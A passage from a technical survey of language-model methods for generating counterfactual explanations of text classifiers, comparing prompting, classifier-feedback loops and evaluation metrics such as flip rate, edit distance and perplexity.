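Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could check counterfactuals. They showed the models human-written edits, some labeled correctly and some incorrectly, and asked them to rate their agreement with each label on a four-point scale. In the table, a score of 3 or 4 counts as acceptance.

| Edited text | Judge | Right label accepted | Wrong label accepted |
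|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb review | GPT-3.5 | 96.4% | 22.6% |
| IMDb review | GPT-4 | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| SNLI premise | GPT-3.5 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| SNLI premise | GPT-4 | 87.7% | 40.5% |
| SNLI hypothesis | GPT-3.5 | 98.6% | 96.5% |
| SNLI hypothesis | GPT-4 | 95.5% | 42.1% |

On SNLI, GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every label it was asked to confirm. The form of the question was part of the problem. For pairs with edited hypotheses, GPT-4 accepted a wrong label 42% of the time, but it was wrong only 24% of the time when asked to choose one of the three labels. It is therefore better to ask a judge to choose a label than to confirm one.

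GPT-4 also rated its own edits highest on SNLI and hate speech. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 14 film reviews where GPT-4 had preferred its own edit to an expert's on every criterion, and disagreed with it on 12. GPT-4 had made unnecessary changes and sometimes left out material such as torture or sexual content. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it prefer the cleaner texts.

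### Writing in other languages

All these experiments used English. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three-step prompt in English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B wrote the edits, and the classifiers being explained were versions of multilingual BERT. The tasks were natural language inference (XNLI) and sorting sentences into seven topics (SIB200).

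The generators either edited the text directly in each language or edited the English version and then translated the result. The table gives flip rates averaged over the three generators, where a flip is any change of label.

| Language | XNLI, direct | XNLI, translated | SIB200, direct | SIB200, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.6% | – | 89.1% | – |
| Arabic | 39.5% | 43.7% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
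| German | 42.4% | 44.9% | 78.4% | 90.0% |
| Spanish | 44.7% | 46.2% | 78.9% | 85.0% |
| Hindi | 39.2% | 42.8% | 85.5% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 35.5% | 43.8% | 87.7% | 87.9% |

Translation gave a higher flip rate than direct editing in 22 of the 30 individual comparisons, but it rewords the whole sentence, including the parts that the English edit left alone. The translated texts were less fluent and about 15% less similar to the originals. In Swahili, Llama3.3-70B's similarity score on XNLI fell from 0.89 to 0.34. Some labels may have changed because of the translation rather than the edit. Researchers could check this by also translating the unedited English text. Direct editing is the better choice for an explanation despite its lower flip rate, because the reader can see what changed.

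Direct editing also had faults. The generators returned the original unchanged for 6.7% of SIB200 texts and 2.1% of XNLI texts, and they sometimes wrote in English when the prompt asked for Arabic or Swahili. Training on the direct edits lowered accuracy in Swahili on both tasks, even when the training set covered all six languages. Wang and colleagues also found that many SIB200 edits changed the classifier's label without changing the text's true topic.

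### The generator's idea of the label

The central weakness of single-pass prompting is that, as with Polyjuice, the explained model plays no part in writing the edit. Let h(z) be the label that the generator itself would give to a text z. At best, the prompt leads the generator to solve

$$x' = \arg\min_z\; d(x,z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) = y'$$

whereas a counterfactual explanation requires f(z) = y′, where f is the explained model. The edit is valid only if the two models agree about the new text.

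Suppose the original review is "The plot drags, and the acting is wooden", and the target label is "positive". A generator might write "The plot drags, but the acting is faultless". Most readers would accept this edit, but it fails because the classifier in the running example gives it only a 0.38 probability of being positive.

Edits written by people can also fail to produce the target label. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, only 59% of crowd workers' edits to SNLI premises produced it. Some of the other edits may have been poor, but some probably failed because the classifier mislabeled them.

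This also helps explain why larger edits have higher flip rates. A small edit may cross the generator's decision boundary but not the classifier's, while a thorough rewrite is likely to go well past both. Prompts that ask for small changes therefore make failures more likely. Mihaila and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a language model replaces "terrible" with "poor" when only a word such as "great" would change the label, so their prompt forbids synonyms.

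Independent tests confirm that failures are common. McAleese and Keane compared five methods on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and for a question-answering dataset. The prompted edits read naturally but often failed to change the label, while methods that used the classifier's gradients to choose substitutions were more reliable. *iFlip* reran FIZLE's naive prompt with newer generators against BERT:

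| Generator | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.4% | 16.4% | 45.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 92.4% | 41.6% | 40.2% | 53.4% |

The generators repeatedly made the mistake of changing only some of the names in a text. For instance, the classifier may label an edited football story as sport if it still mentions the club.

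Running the classifier exposes failed edits, but it does not solve the more serious problem that prompting tends to miss the strange features a classifier has learned to rely on. For example, if a generator sees only the text and its label, nothing would lead it to add or remove "It is interesting to note that", the phrase Ross and colleagues used to plant a fault in a classifier. Its valid edits will mostly involve words that people would also consider important, which can make the basis for the classifier's predictions look more sensible than it is.

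## Feeding the classifier's response back to the generator

A prompt can also list the words that most affected the classifier's prediction, or give the classifier's output for an earlier attempt. Both require running the classifier during generation.

### Telling the generator where to edit

*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tests two ways of involving the classifier. One uses the classifier's gradients to rank the words of the text, then lists the top quarter in the prompt as words the generator must change. The prompt also contains a worked example with its own word list. For the eight-word film review, the list would have two words, perhaps "superb" and "but".

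The other way leaves the list out and checks the results. The generator writes several edits x̂₁, …, x̂ₙ (five for a film review, ten for an SNLI pair), the classifier labels each of them, and the method returns

$$x' = \arg\min_{\hat x_i:\, f(\hat x_i)=y'} d(\hat x_i, x)$$

where d counts the tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. This is the definition of a counterfactual with the search limited to a handful of candidates. If none of them gets the target label, the method returns the closest one anyway.

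The explained models were BERT-based classifiers. The table gives the flip rate, followed by the average number of token edits.

| Help from the classifier | IMDb, Llama 3.1 8B | IMDb, GPT-4o-mini | SNLI, Llama 3.1 8B | SNLI, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% (46.2) | 94% (47.5) | 45% (5.3) | 50% (3.7) |
| Word list | 94% (45.4) | 97% (43.9) | 40% (4.4) | 44% (3.8) |
| Checking | 99% (34.6) | 99% (34.5) | 84% (3.7) | 75% (3.1) |
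| Both | 100% (32.7) | 99% (36.6) | 73% (3.3) | 63% (3.1) |

Checking the results raised every flip rate and made the edits smaller. The word list had little effect on film reviews and lowered the flip rate on SNLI, even when the method checked the results. MiCE, which needs a specially trained editor, had flip rates of 100% on film reviews and 85% on SNLI.

The generators followed the lists. On SNLI, they changed 70–75% of the listed words, compared with at most 40% without a list. But the lists did not include replacements. In one hostile review, GPT-4o-mini changed "try" to "consider", "look" to "glance" and "matches" to "fits", and the label stayed negative. A word can also be important because it counts against the prediction. In one of the paper's prompts, the classifier had labelled a scathing review of a Canadian horror film positive, and the target label was "negative". The 50 words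 that the generator had to change included "terrible", "idiotic", "worst" and "dull", which already favour the target.

Extra attempts do not help every text equally. If each attempt on SNLI had an independent 45% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.7% of the time. Llama 3.1 reached 84%, so some sentence pairs must be much harder than others.

### Worked examples that passed a check

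In FIZLE's guided form, the language model picks out the important words. *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3 8B did this for AG News, it listed words that were not in the text for 64.5% of articles. The paper's ZeroCF method instead uses one of four attribution methods to get the important words from a BERT classifier, then puts them in a prompt without worked examples.

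FitCF then uses ZeroCF to produce worked examples:

1. Group the dataset's texts into clusters with similar meanings.
2. Take the texts nearest the centre of each cluster and have ZeroCF edit them.
3. Run BERT on the edits, discard any that leave its label unchanged, and replace them until there are ten examples for AG News or eight for SST-2.
4. Give the generator these examples, the new text, its important words and the target label.

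BERT therefore checks the examples but not the final edit. The table shows the reported flip rates, with ranges covering the four attribution methods.

| Dataset and generator | FIZLE | ZeroCF | FitCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, Llama 3 8B | 93.5% | 93.5–98.0% | 94.0–96.0% |
| AG News, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0% | 51.0–68.0% | 56.0–62.0% |
| AG News, Qwen2.5-72B | 21.5% | 16.7–25.0% | 39.0–77.0% |
| SST-2, Llama 3 8B | 95.5% | 94.0–99.5% | 99.8–100% |
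| SST-2, Qwen2.5-32B | 86.8% | 70.5–93.0% | 89.0–90.5% |
| SST-2, Qwen2.5-72B | 92.0% | 85.0–92.0% | 95.0–96.5% |

FitCF helped Qwen2.5-72B most, largely because of the number of examples. With half as many, the model's flip rate on AG News fell to 13.5–18%. It was 37–41.5% without the word lists and 34–42.5% without BERT's check.

However, these flip rates come from the language model that wrote each edit, not from BERT. The model answered yes or no when asked whether the original and the edit belonged to different categories. Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-72B's low scores to its better grasp of context, which would make it a stricter judge but has no bearing on BERT. Flip rates can depend heavily on the judge. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 8B's FIZLE edits to AG News changed the label for 60% of articles when Llama itself classified them, but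 for only 39% when a BERT classifier did. The FitCF results therefore show that the examples help a language model write edits that the same model judges to have changed category, but whether BERT's attributions help to explain BERT remains untested.

### Test, give feedback, try again

iFlip runs the explained model on every edit and lets the generator retry after a failure. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, define it by

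$$x'_0 = G(x, y, y'), \qquad x'_k = G(x, x'_{k-1}, y, y', r_k)$$

where G is the generator, y the original label and r_k the feedback before retry k. The procedure is:

1. The generator edits the text towards the target label.
2. The explained model labels the edit. If it gives the target label, the loop stops and returns the edit.
3. Otherwise, the generator receives feedback along with its last attempt, writes a new edit and goes back to step 2, for at most five retries.

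The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its current label, a list of important words, or the generator's written critique of its own attempt. One version uses all three.

One AG News item reports that the mining company Gold Fields won an appeal in its fight against a hostile $7.1 billion takeover. BERT labels it "Business", and the target label is "World". In the first attempt, Gold Fields wins a "global appeal" that raises concerns at the United Nations, and BERT still labels the text "Business". The next attempt, which does not mention the takeover, adds a debate "on the world stage" about mining and international stability, and BERT labels it "World".

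To measure progress over the rounds, Wang and colleagues define flip@k as the share of texts with at least one success in the first k rounds:

$$\text{flip@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} z_i^{(t)} \ge 1\right]$$

Here z is 1 if the edit of text i in round t flips the label, and 0 otherwise. If the label of one of four texts flips in round 1, two flip in round 3 and one never does, flip@1 is 0.25 and flip@3 is 0.75. The measure never falls as k grows, and it can rise even if the feedback is useless, because each retry is another chance to flip the label.

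### Results with Llama 3.3 70B

The next table gives the flip rate for BERT classifiers, followed by how similar in meaning the edit is to the original, with a maximum of 1. The word-list row is the guided prompt of Nguyen and colleagues without their checking step. Causal What-Ifs, a method by Yash Narendra and Niladri Chatterjee, also revises its edits over several rounds, but through reflection, without feedback from the classifier.

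| Method | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 0.924 (0.87) | 0.416 (0.71) | 0.402 (0.90) | 0.534 (0.93) |
| Word list | 0.887 (0.87) | 0.526 (0.69) | 0.307 (0.85) | 0.271 (0.94) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.922 (0.79) | 0.636 (0.46) | 0.372 (0.82) | 0.420 (0.90) |
| iFlip, confidence | 0.996 (0.88) | 0.890 (0.47) | 0.580 (0.76) | 0.642 (0.84) |
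| iFlip, SHAP words | 0.996 (0.88) | 0.860 (0.48) | 0.522 (0.74) | 0.606 (0.83) |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.996 (0.90) | 0.900 (0.53) | 0.566 (0.82) | 0.680 (0.86) |
| iFlip, combined | 1.000 (0.90) | 0.975 (0.46) | 0.592 (0.86) | 0.602 (0.93) |

The largest gain is on AG News, where written critiques more than doubled FIZLE's flip rate. But similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.53, which means the edits replaced much more of each story. Causal What-Ifs did worse than iFlip with critiques on both measures.

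On IMDb, Llama needed an average of 0.01 retries per review, so nearly all its first attempts succeeded without feedback. The improvement over FIZLE on this dataset must come almost entirely from the opening prompt, which names the target label and adds a hint for the task.

The SNLI gains depend on the classifier. When Wang and colleagues used iFlip to explain RoBERTa instead of BERT, written critiques gave flip rates of 0.730 for premises and 0.815 for hypotheses. FIZLE reached higher rates, 0.759 and 0.821, with a single attempt, and its edits stayed closer to the originals.

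The reported flip rate also counts any change of label, although the loop stops only when the classifier predicts the target label. In one SNLI pair, the hypothesis is "The girl is outside", BERT's original label is "neutral" and the target is "contradiction". The fourth round's edit put the girl indoors on a pink scooter, which contradicts the hypothesis. BERT labeled the new pair "entailment", so the edit counts as a flip even though it missed the target. It is still informative because it exposes a clear error by BERT.

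### Feedback or just more attempts?

Wang and colleagues tested what the feedback contributes by running iFlip with less useful versions of it. OLMo2-7B was the generator, and BERT was the model being explained. The table gives the flip rates.

| Feedback | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
| Random words | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
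| Least important words (SHAP) | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.612 | 0.780 |
| Most important words (SHAP) | 0.968 | 0.802 | 0.587 | 0.760 |
| Confidence | 0.964 | 0.784 | 0.660 | 0.826 |
| Written critique | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.770 |

Retrying without feedback reached 0.742 on AG News, compared with 0.308 for FIZLE with the same generator. Averaged over the four columns, random words gave 0.80, higher than written critiques (0.78) and all four attribution methods tested (0.75 to 0.79). Only confidence did better, at 0.81. The paper emphasises that the most important words produced a 1.09% higher flip rate than the least important ones, with 11% less editing, but this is a small advantage for a method meant to show the generator which words matter.

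Part of the reason may be that the word lists contain at least ten words. The SNLI pair about the man in a robe making designs in the dirt has only 16 words, so its ten most important words would overlap heavily with ten chosen at random. The wording of the feedback may also be a problem. The confidence and attribution prompts in the paper's appendix state that the edit already has the desired label and instruct the generator to make the edit smaller. But the loop ends when an edit succeeds, so the generator receives this feedback only when its edit doesn't have the desired label.

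The main comparison includes Nguyen and colleagues' word-list prompt, which gets one attempt, but not their checking method. A fairer test of feedback would compare iFlip with the checking method at the same number of attempts.

### When to stop

When OLMo2-7B had to continue through all the rounds instead of stopping at the first success, the flip rate with written critiques fell from 0.735 to 0.548 on AG News and from 0.638 to 0.387 on SNLI premises, because later edits undid earlier successes. In the pair about the man in the robe, the carpet-cleaning edit succeeded, but the next round put back the detail that he was making designs outside, and BERT returned to "neutral".

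This experiment shows that discarding a successful edit is harmful, but it doesn't show that the search should stop once it finds one. A program could save the first valid edit and use the remaining rounds to look for a smaller one, as Gilo and Markovitch's search does. iFlip returns the first edit that succeeds, without checking whether every change in it was necessary.

### The cost

iFlip needs few runs of the classifier. It tests at most six edits per text, compared with up to 420 for MiCE. With Llama 3.3 70B, it averaged 0.80 retries on AG News and 2.75 on SNLI premises, or about 1.8 and 3.8 tests per text. SHAP and LIME add many more runs because they score words by repeatedly altering the text.

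The language model accounts for most of the running time. Written critiques require it to generate a second text for every retry, so with OLMo2-7B on AG News they took 17.9 hours, compared with 7.3 for confidence feedback. Later rounds also make larger edits. Similarity to the original fell faster after the fourth round, so Wang and colleagues suggest stopping after three or four rounds when the edited text needs to stay close to the original.

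### A reason, or an edit that works

A valid edit shows that the explained model answers differently on the new text. It is weaker evidence of what the model relied on in the original, especially after several retries, because the loop accepts any edit that produces the target label, and an easy way to produce it is to keep adding material typical of that label. The Gold Fields edit shows that BERT associates the United Nations and global stability with "World", but it doesn't show which part of the takeover story made BERT answer "Business".

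Written critiques do little to focus the search. The prompt for a critique contains the original text and its label, the failed edit, and the target label. Apart from the original label, its only information about the classifier is that the last edit failed, so the generator's critique is a guess at the reason.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much generators depend on such guesses. They trained a simple classifier on IMDb with the labels swapped, so that it classified most favourable reviews as negative and was 17% accurate. They prompted the generators to adapt to the reversed labels.

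| Generator and method | Ordinary classifier | Reversed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, word list | 94% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, word list | 97% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini, checking | 99% | 79% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the generators rely on their own knowledge instead of the classifier's reasoning. The ordinary classifier was built on BERT and the reversed one was a logistic regression, so the swapped labels may not account for the whole drop. Checking held up better, but it allowed five attempts. If attempts were independent, a 25% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 76%. They also described the swapped labels in the prompt, which a developer looking for an unknown fault could not do.

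Most iFlip edits also work on a different classifier. When Llama made the edits using written critiques, they flipped BERT's label for 90% of AG News articles and RoBERTa's for 78%. This suggests that the edits mainly change ordinary signs of a topic, which any competent news classifier would use, and seldom exploit a peculiarity of BERT.

The user study does not settle the question either. Three people rated edits of 10 AG News articles on a six-point scale. iFlip with written critiques averaged 5.10 for how completely the edit explained the outcome, compared with 3.27 for FIZLE and 2.83 for the word-list prompt, and it also led on satisfaction and feasibility. But the study was tiny, and its scoring favored edits that would convince a person. The instructions give the example of a business story that a model relabels as sport when "this quarter" becomes "this sports quarter". They suggest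 a score of 1 or 2 because the topic is still business, even though the edit would be strong evidence that the model relies on a single word.

A developer can better identify which changes led the classifier to switch labels by undoing the changes in a successful edit one at a time and running the classifier after each. If the classifier still predicts the target label after a phrase is restored, that change was unnecessary. This test takes only a few more runs of the classifier and resembles the condition that Martens and Provost imposed on word deletions.

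## Measuring label flip, minimality and fluency

Papers on counterfactuals report flip rates, edit sizes and fluency scores but calculate them differently, and a poor edit can score well on any one of them. The review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" can illustrate the calculations. It has eight words, and the classifier gives it a 0.91 probability of being positive.

### Flip rate

There are two versions of the flip rate. For N texts, where x′ᵢ is the edited version of xᵢ and y′ᵢ is its target label, they are

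$$FR_{\text{any}} = \frac{n_{\text{any}}}{N}, \qquad FR_{\text{target}} = \frac{n_{\text{target}}}{N}$$

Here n_any is the number of texts for which f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ), and n_target is the number for which f(x′ᵢ) = y′ᵢ. With two labels, the two rates are equal. Of the five edits to the film review shown earlier, only "decent" fails to change the label, so a method that made these edits to five similar reviews would have a flip rate of 0.8.

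With more than two labels, the two versions can differ. Suppose a method tries to turn four business stories into sports stories, and the classifier labels the results "Sports", "Sports", "World" and "Business". The flip rate is 0.75 if any change of label counts and 0.5 if only a change to "Sports" counts. *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for counterfactual generators, counts any change, while the survey by Wang and colleagues counts only changes to the target label.

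The benchmark also measures the average rise in the target label's probability:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(p(y'_i \mid x'_i) - p(y'_i \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

This gives partial credit to edits that raise the target label's probability without flipping the label. Changing "superb" to "decent" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.09 to 0.32, a gain of 0.23, while changing it to "wooden" raises it by 0.84. When the explained model was a BERT classifier for SNLI, CREST and Llama 2 both changed the label for 39% of pairs, but the average gain was 0.10 for CREST and 0.33 for Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues take such a gap as a sign that edits stop close to the decision boundary. Some of CREST's edits may instead have changed the label to one other than the target, since SNLI has three labels and the benchmark counts any change as a flip.

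### Edit distance

The usual measure of edit size is the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It is 1 for the "wooden" edit. For "A dreary mess that I switched off after an hour" it is 10, because the edit replaces all eight words and adds two. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers divide by the length of the original or by that of the longer text:

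$$\frac{d(x,x')}{|x|} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{d(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}$$

Both measures give 0.125 for the "wooden" edit. For the "dreary mess" edit, the first gives 1.25 and the second gives 1. Ross and colleagues use the first and describe it as running from 0 to 1, but it goes above 1 when an edit adds enough text. The second cannot exceed 1, so it does not show how much text a method adds. Replacing the eight-word review with an unrelated 80-word one would also score 1.

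A more serious problem is that averaging the distance over successful edits only can favor a method that fails more often. Suppose two methods each edit ten reviews, and both flip nine of them by changing one word. The first method also flips the tenth, by changing six words, while the second fails on it. The average successful edit is then 1.5 words for the first method and 1.0 for the second. Including failed edits does not solve the problem, because if the second method returned the tenth review unchanged, its average would fall to 0.9.

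CEval averages edit size only over successes, so on SNLI CREST has the smallest average edit, 3.5 tokens compared with 4.1 for crowd workers. But CREST changed the label for only 39% of pairs, compared with 75% for the crowd workers. Gilo and Markovitch avoid this problem by assigning every failure a default counterfactual, the nearest training text to which the classifier gives the target label. If that text were ten words away from the tenth review, the second method's average would rise to 1.9.

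### Editing there and back

The average edit size does not show whether smaller edits were possible. The back-and-forth test of Filandrianos and colleagues can sometimes show this. The method being tested edits its own counterfactual back to the original label. If this return edit is larger than the first edit, the method missed a smaller one, because reversing the first edit would also have restored the original label.

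A return edit that is smaller than the first edit does not show whether the first was minimal. Suppose the smallest edit that makes a two-label classifier call a review negative changes two words. Restoring either word must then make the review positive again, because otherwise a one-word edit would have been enough. A one-word return edit therefore exists even though the two-word edit was minimal. The test is also lenient, because a perfect method that optimized only for size could always return from a minimal edit by changing one word, but the test counts a return edit as too large only if it is larger than the edit before it.

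Filandrianos and colleagues compared MiCE and Polyjuice with TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. Starting from 500 IMDb reviews and the Newsgroups posts, they fed each editor's output back into it several times, using the RoBERTa classifiers from the MiCE paper. The first four rows of the table show how many more words an edit changed than the one before it, on average, with smaller edits counted as zero.

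| Measure | MiCE | Polyjuice | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, first return | 0.86 | 6.21 | 0.01 |
| IMDb, average of nine comparisons | 4.73 | 2.22 | 0.49 |
| Newsgroups, first return | 11.11 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Newsgroups, average of nine comparisons | 6.11 | 1.21 | 0.46 |
| IMDb flip rate, first edit | 100% | 87% | 62% |
| IMDb flip rate, ninth edit | 86% | 97% | 79% |

On IMDb, MiCE's first edit back to the original label was less than one word too long on average, but its next edit, which changed the label again, was about 11 words too long. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that phrases left over from the original review make it easier to return to the original label than to leave it. MiCE's flip rate also fell below 100% when it was given its own edited reviews as input, so its perfect score depended on the test set.

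Polyjuice's large excess on IMDb comes from deleting most of the review. In the first two rounds it erased over 70% of the text in 83% of cases, and the average review shrank from 204 tokens to 29. After that there was little left to delete, and its excess fell. TextFooler's near-zero excess does not prove that its edits were minimal. Its first edit changed the label for only 62% of reviews.

### Embedding similarity

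Edit distance treats "superb" to "excellent" and "superb" to "wooden" as equally large changes. To measure the change in meaning, researchers use a sentence-embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, u for the original and v for the edit, and calculate the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Suppose, in an invented example, that each embedding has two numbers, the first for the topic and the second for the opinion. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such clear roles.) If the original review is (10, 2) and the "wooden" version is (10, −2), their similarity is 0.92. A paraphrase such as "A fine cast rescues a slow story" might be (6, 5), which has a similarity of 0.88 to the original. So the version with the opposite opinion scores higher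 than the paraphrase that agrees with the original.

Results for iFlip suggest that real embeddings behave similarly. With Llama 3.3 70B and combined feedback, iFlip reversed BERT's label for every IMDb review, yet the edited reviews had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals. An edited review can therefore score high even if its opinion has completely changed. This is partly desirable, since a counterfactual should keep the same topic, but the score doesn't show how many words changed or whether the changes were necessary.

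### Perplexity and masked-word loss

Most fluency scores measure how well a language model predicts the text. Perplexity uses a model that reads from left to right, usually GPT-2:

$$PPL(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Some researchers divide the perplexity of the edited text by that of the original.

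Ross and colleagues use a masked language model instead. They hide one token at a time, record how badly T5 predicts it from the words on both sides, and average this loss over the whole text. They then divide the average for the edited text by the average for the original:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log q(x'_i \mid x'_{\setminus i})}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log q(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

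where q is T5's probability for the hidden token, and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. The ideal value is 1.

For the film review, treat each word as one token. Suppose that GPT-2 gives each of the first seven words a probability of 0.1 and T5 gives each of them 0.5, whatever the last word is. The scores then depend on the last word:

| Last word | GPT-2's probability | Perplexity | Perplexity ratio | T5's probability | Loss ratio |
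|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb (original) | 0.02 | 12.2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| good | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| wooden | 0.001 | 17.8 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| refund | 0.0000001 | 56.2 | 4.6 | 0.0000001 | 2.7 |

Perplexity is correctly highest for "refund", but it is lowest for the blandest word, "good", and "wooden" scores worse than the original only because fewer writers would choose it. A nonsensical word also raises perplexity less in a longer text, so it can go unnoticed. In a 230-word review with the same probabilities, changing "superb" to "refund" would raise the perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.6.

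A ratio with a target of 1 penalises bland text in principle, but an average near 1 may combine edits that are too predictable with others that are too odd. In the MiCE experiments on IMDb, the average was 0.981 for the full method and 0.960 for the version whose editor had no training on the task, so the edited reviews were on average slightly more predictable than the originals. MiCE's editor and the model that scores the text are both T5 models of the same size, which may bias the scores in favour of MiCE's edits.

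### Different scores for the same method

Results for MiCE on IMDb show how hard it is to compare scores from different papers. Ross and colleagues report that it changed 17.3% of the words, and Nguyen and colleagues report 38.5 token edits. These figures roughly agree, since 17.3% of an average review is about 40 words. For fluency, Ross and colleagues report a loss ratio of 0.981, while Nguyen and colleagues report a perplexity of 62.1. Filandrianos and colleagues give a perplexity of 4.25, although they also used GPT-2. That figure is probably the logarithm of the perplexity, since e^4.25 is about 70, which is close to 62.1.

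Flip rates also vary between papers. MiCE flipped all the IMDb labels in those three papers but only 72% in the CREST paper, where the test conditions were different. On Newsgroups, Ross and colleagues report a flip rate of 99.2%, while Filandrianos and colleagues report 87% for the first edit with the same classifier.

Wang and colleagues point out that filtering creates a further bias. Some methods use GPT-2 to discard ungrammatical candidates, which gives them an advantage over unfiltered methods when GPT-2 also scores fluency. Only tests that run several methods on the same texts, with the same classifier and formulas, can support a ranking.

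### Methods compared on the same texts

In CEval, Nguyen and colleagues tested four methods on 488 IMDb reviews and on SNLI pairs, with BERT classifiers as the explained models. The methods were MiCE, CREST, GBDA (an attack that uses gradients to choose replacement words while penalising unnatural text) and Llama 2 with one worked example in its prompt. They included existing edits by experts and crowd workers for comparison. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) graded grammar, cohesiveness and fluency from 1 to 5, and the last column averages the three grades.

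| Dataset and writer | Flip rate | Token edits | Perplexity | ChatGPT's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 62.1 | 2.77 |
| IMDb, GBDA | 97% | 46.1 | 84.1 | 2.30 |
| IMDb, CREST | 71% | 70.5 | 44.7 | 2.27 |
| IMDb, Llama 2 | 70% | 73.9 | 41.3 | 3.14 |
| IMDb, experts | 81% | 29.3 | 56.2 | 2.96 |
| IMDb, crowd workers | 85% | 25.0 | 52.4 | 2.93 |
| SNLI, MiCE | 85% | 5.6 | 160 | 3.33 |
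| SNLI, GBDA | 94% | 4.9 | 143 | 2.16 |
| SNLI, CREST | 39% | 3.5 | 60.9 | 2.72 |
| SNLI, Llama 2 | 39% | 6.2 | 57.0 | 3.63 |
| SNLI, crowd workers | 75% | 4.1 | 72.1 | 3.58 |

MiCE and GBDA, which use the classifier while editing, flipped the most labels but had the worst perplexities. Llama 2 wrote the most fluent text by both perplexity and ChatGPT's grades, but often failed to flip the label. CREST's IMDb edits had a better perplexity than the human ones but received the lowest fluency grade from ChatGPT.

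Both GPT-2 and ChatGPT also scored Llama 2's text above human writing, which Nguyen and colleagues consider a possible sign that language models are biased judges. They found that Mistral 7B ranked the sources of text in nearly the same order as ChatGPT. Mistral 7B is therefore a cheaper substitute for ChatGPT, but the similar rankings do not show that either model agrees with people. SNLI pairs labelled "entailment" also scored higher for fluency than those labelled "contradiction", so a method could score higher just because of the labels it targets.

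McAleese and Keane compared five methods on 1,000 texts from SST-2 and 1,000 from QNLI, where the labels show whether a passage answers a question. Each dataset had its own BERT classifier. They used GPT-4 Turbo to write the FIZLE edits and a simpler version of CLOSS that does not optimise the embeddings. Similarity here is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, and perplexity is the median under GPT-2.

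| Method | SST-2: flip rate | SST-2: similarity | SST-2: perplexity | QNLI: flip rate | QNLI: similarity | QNLI: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

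Both studies found a trade-off between flip rate and predictable text. The method with the highest flip rate on each dataset used the classifier's gradients, and its perplexity was well above that of the methods that let a language model write freely. The trade-off is not inevitable, since CLOSS flipped more labels than HotFlip on both datasets and also had lower perplexity.

Wang and colleagues describe another trade-off, in which smaller edits typically flip fewer labels. It appears when one generator makes edits of different sizes, as with the two forms of FIZLE on QNLI, but it does not hold across methods. On IMDb, MiCE flipped every label with about half as many token edits as Llama 2. On QNLI, CLOSS had both the highest flip rate and the smallest edits.

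The relation between edit size and perplexity also varies by method and dataset. McAleese and Keane report that for substitution methods, perplexity rises with the number of changes. The averages for HotFlip and CLOSS fit that on QNLI but not on SST-2. For methods that generate whole texts, the relation is reversed on SST-2, where Polyjuice made the largest edits and had the lowest perplexity. A language model that rewrites more of a sentence can replace more of its unusual wording, so low perplexity may mean that the edit has discarded too much of the original.

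### Whether the scores match human ratings

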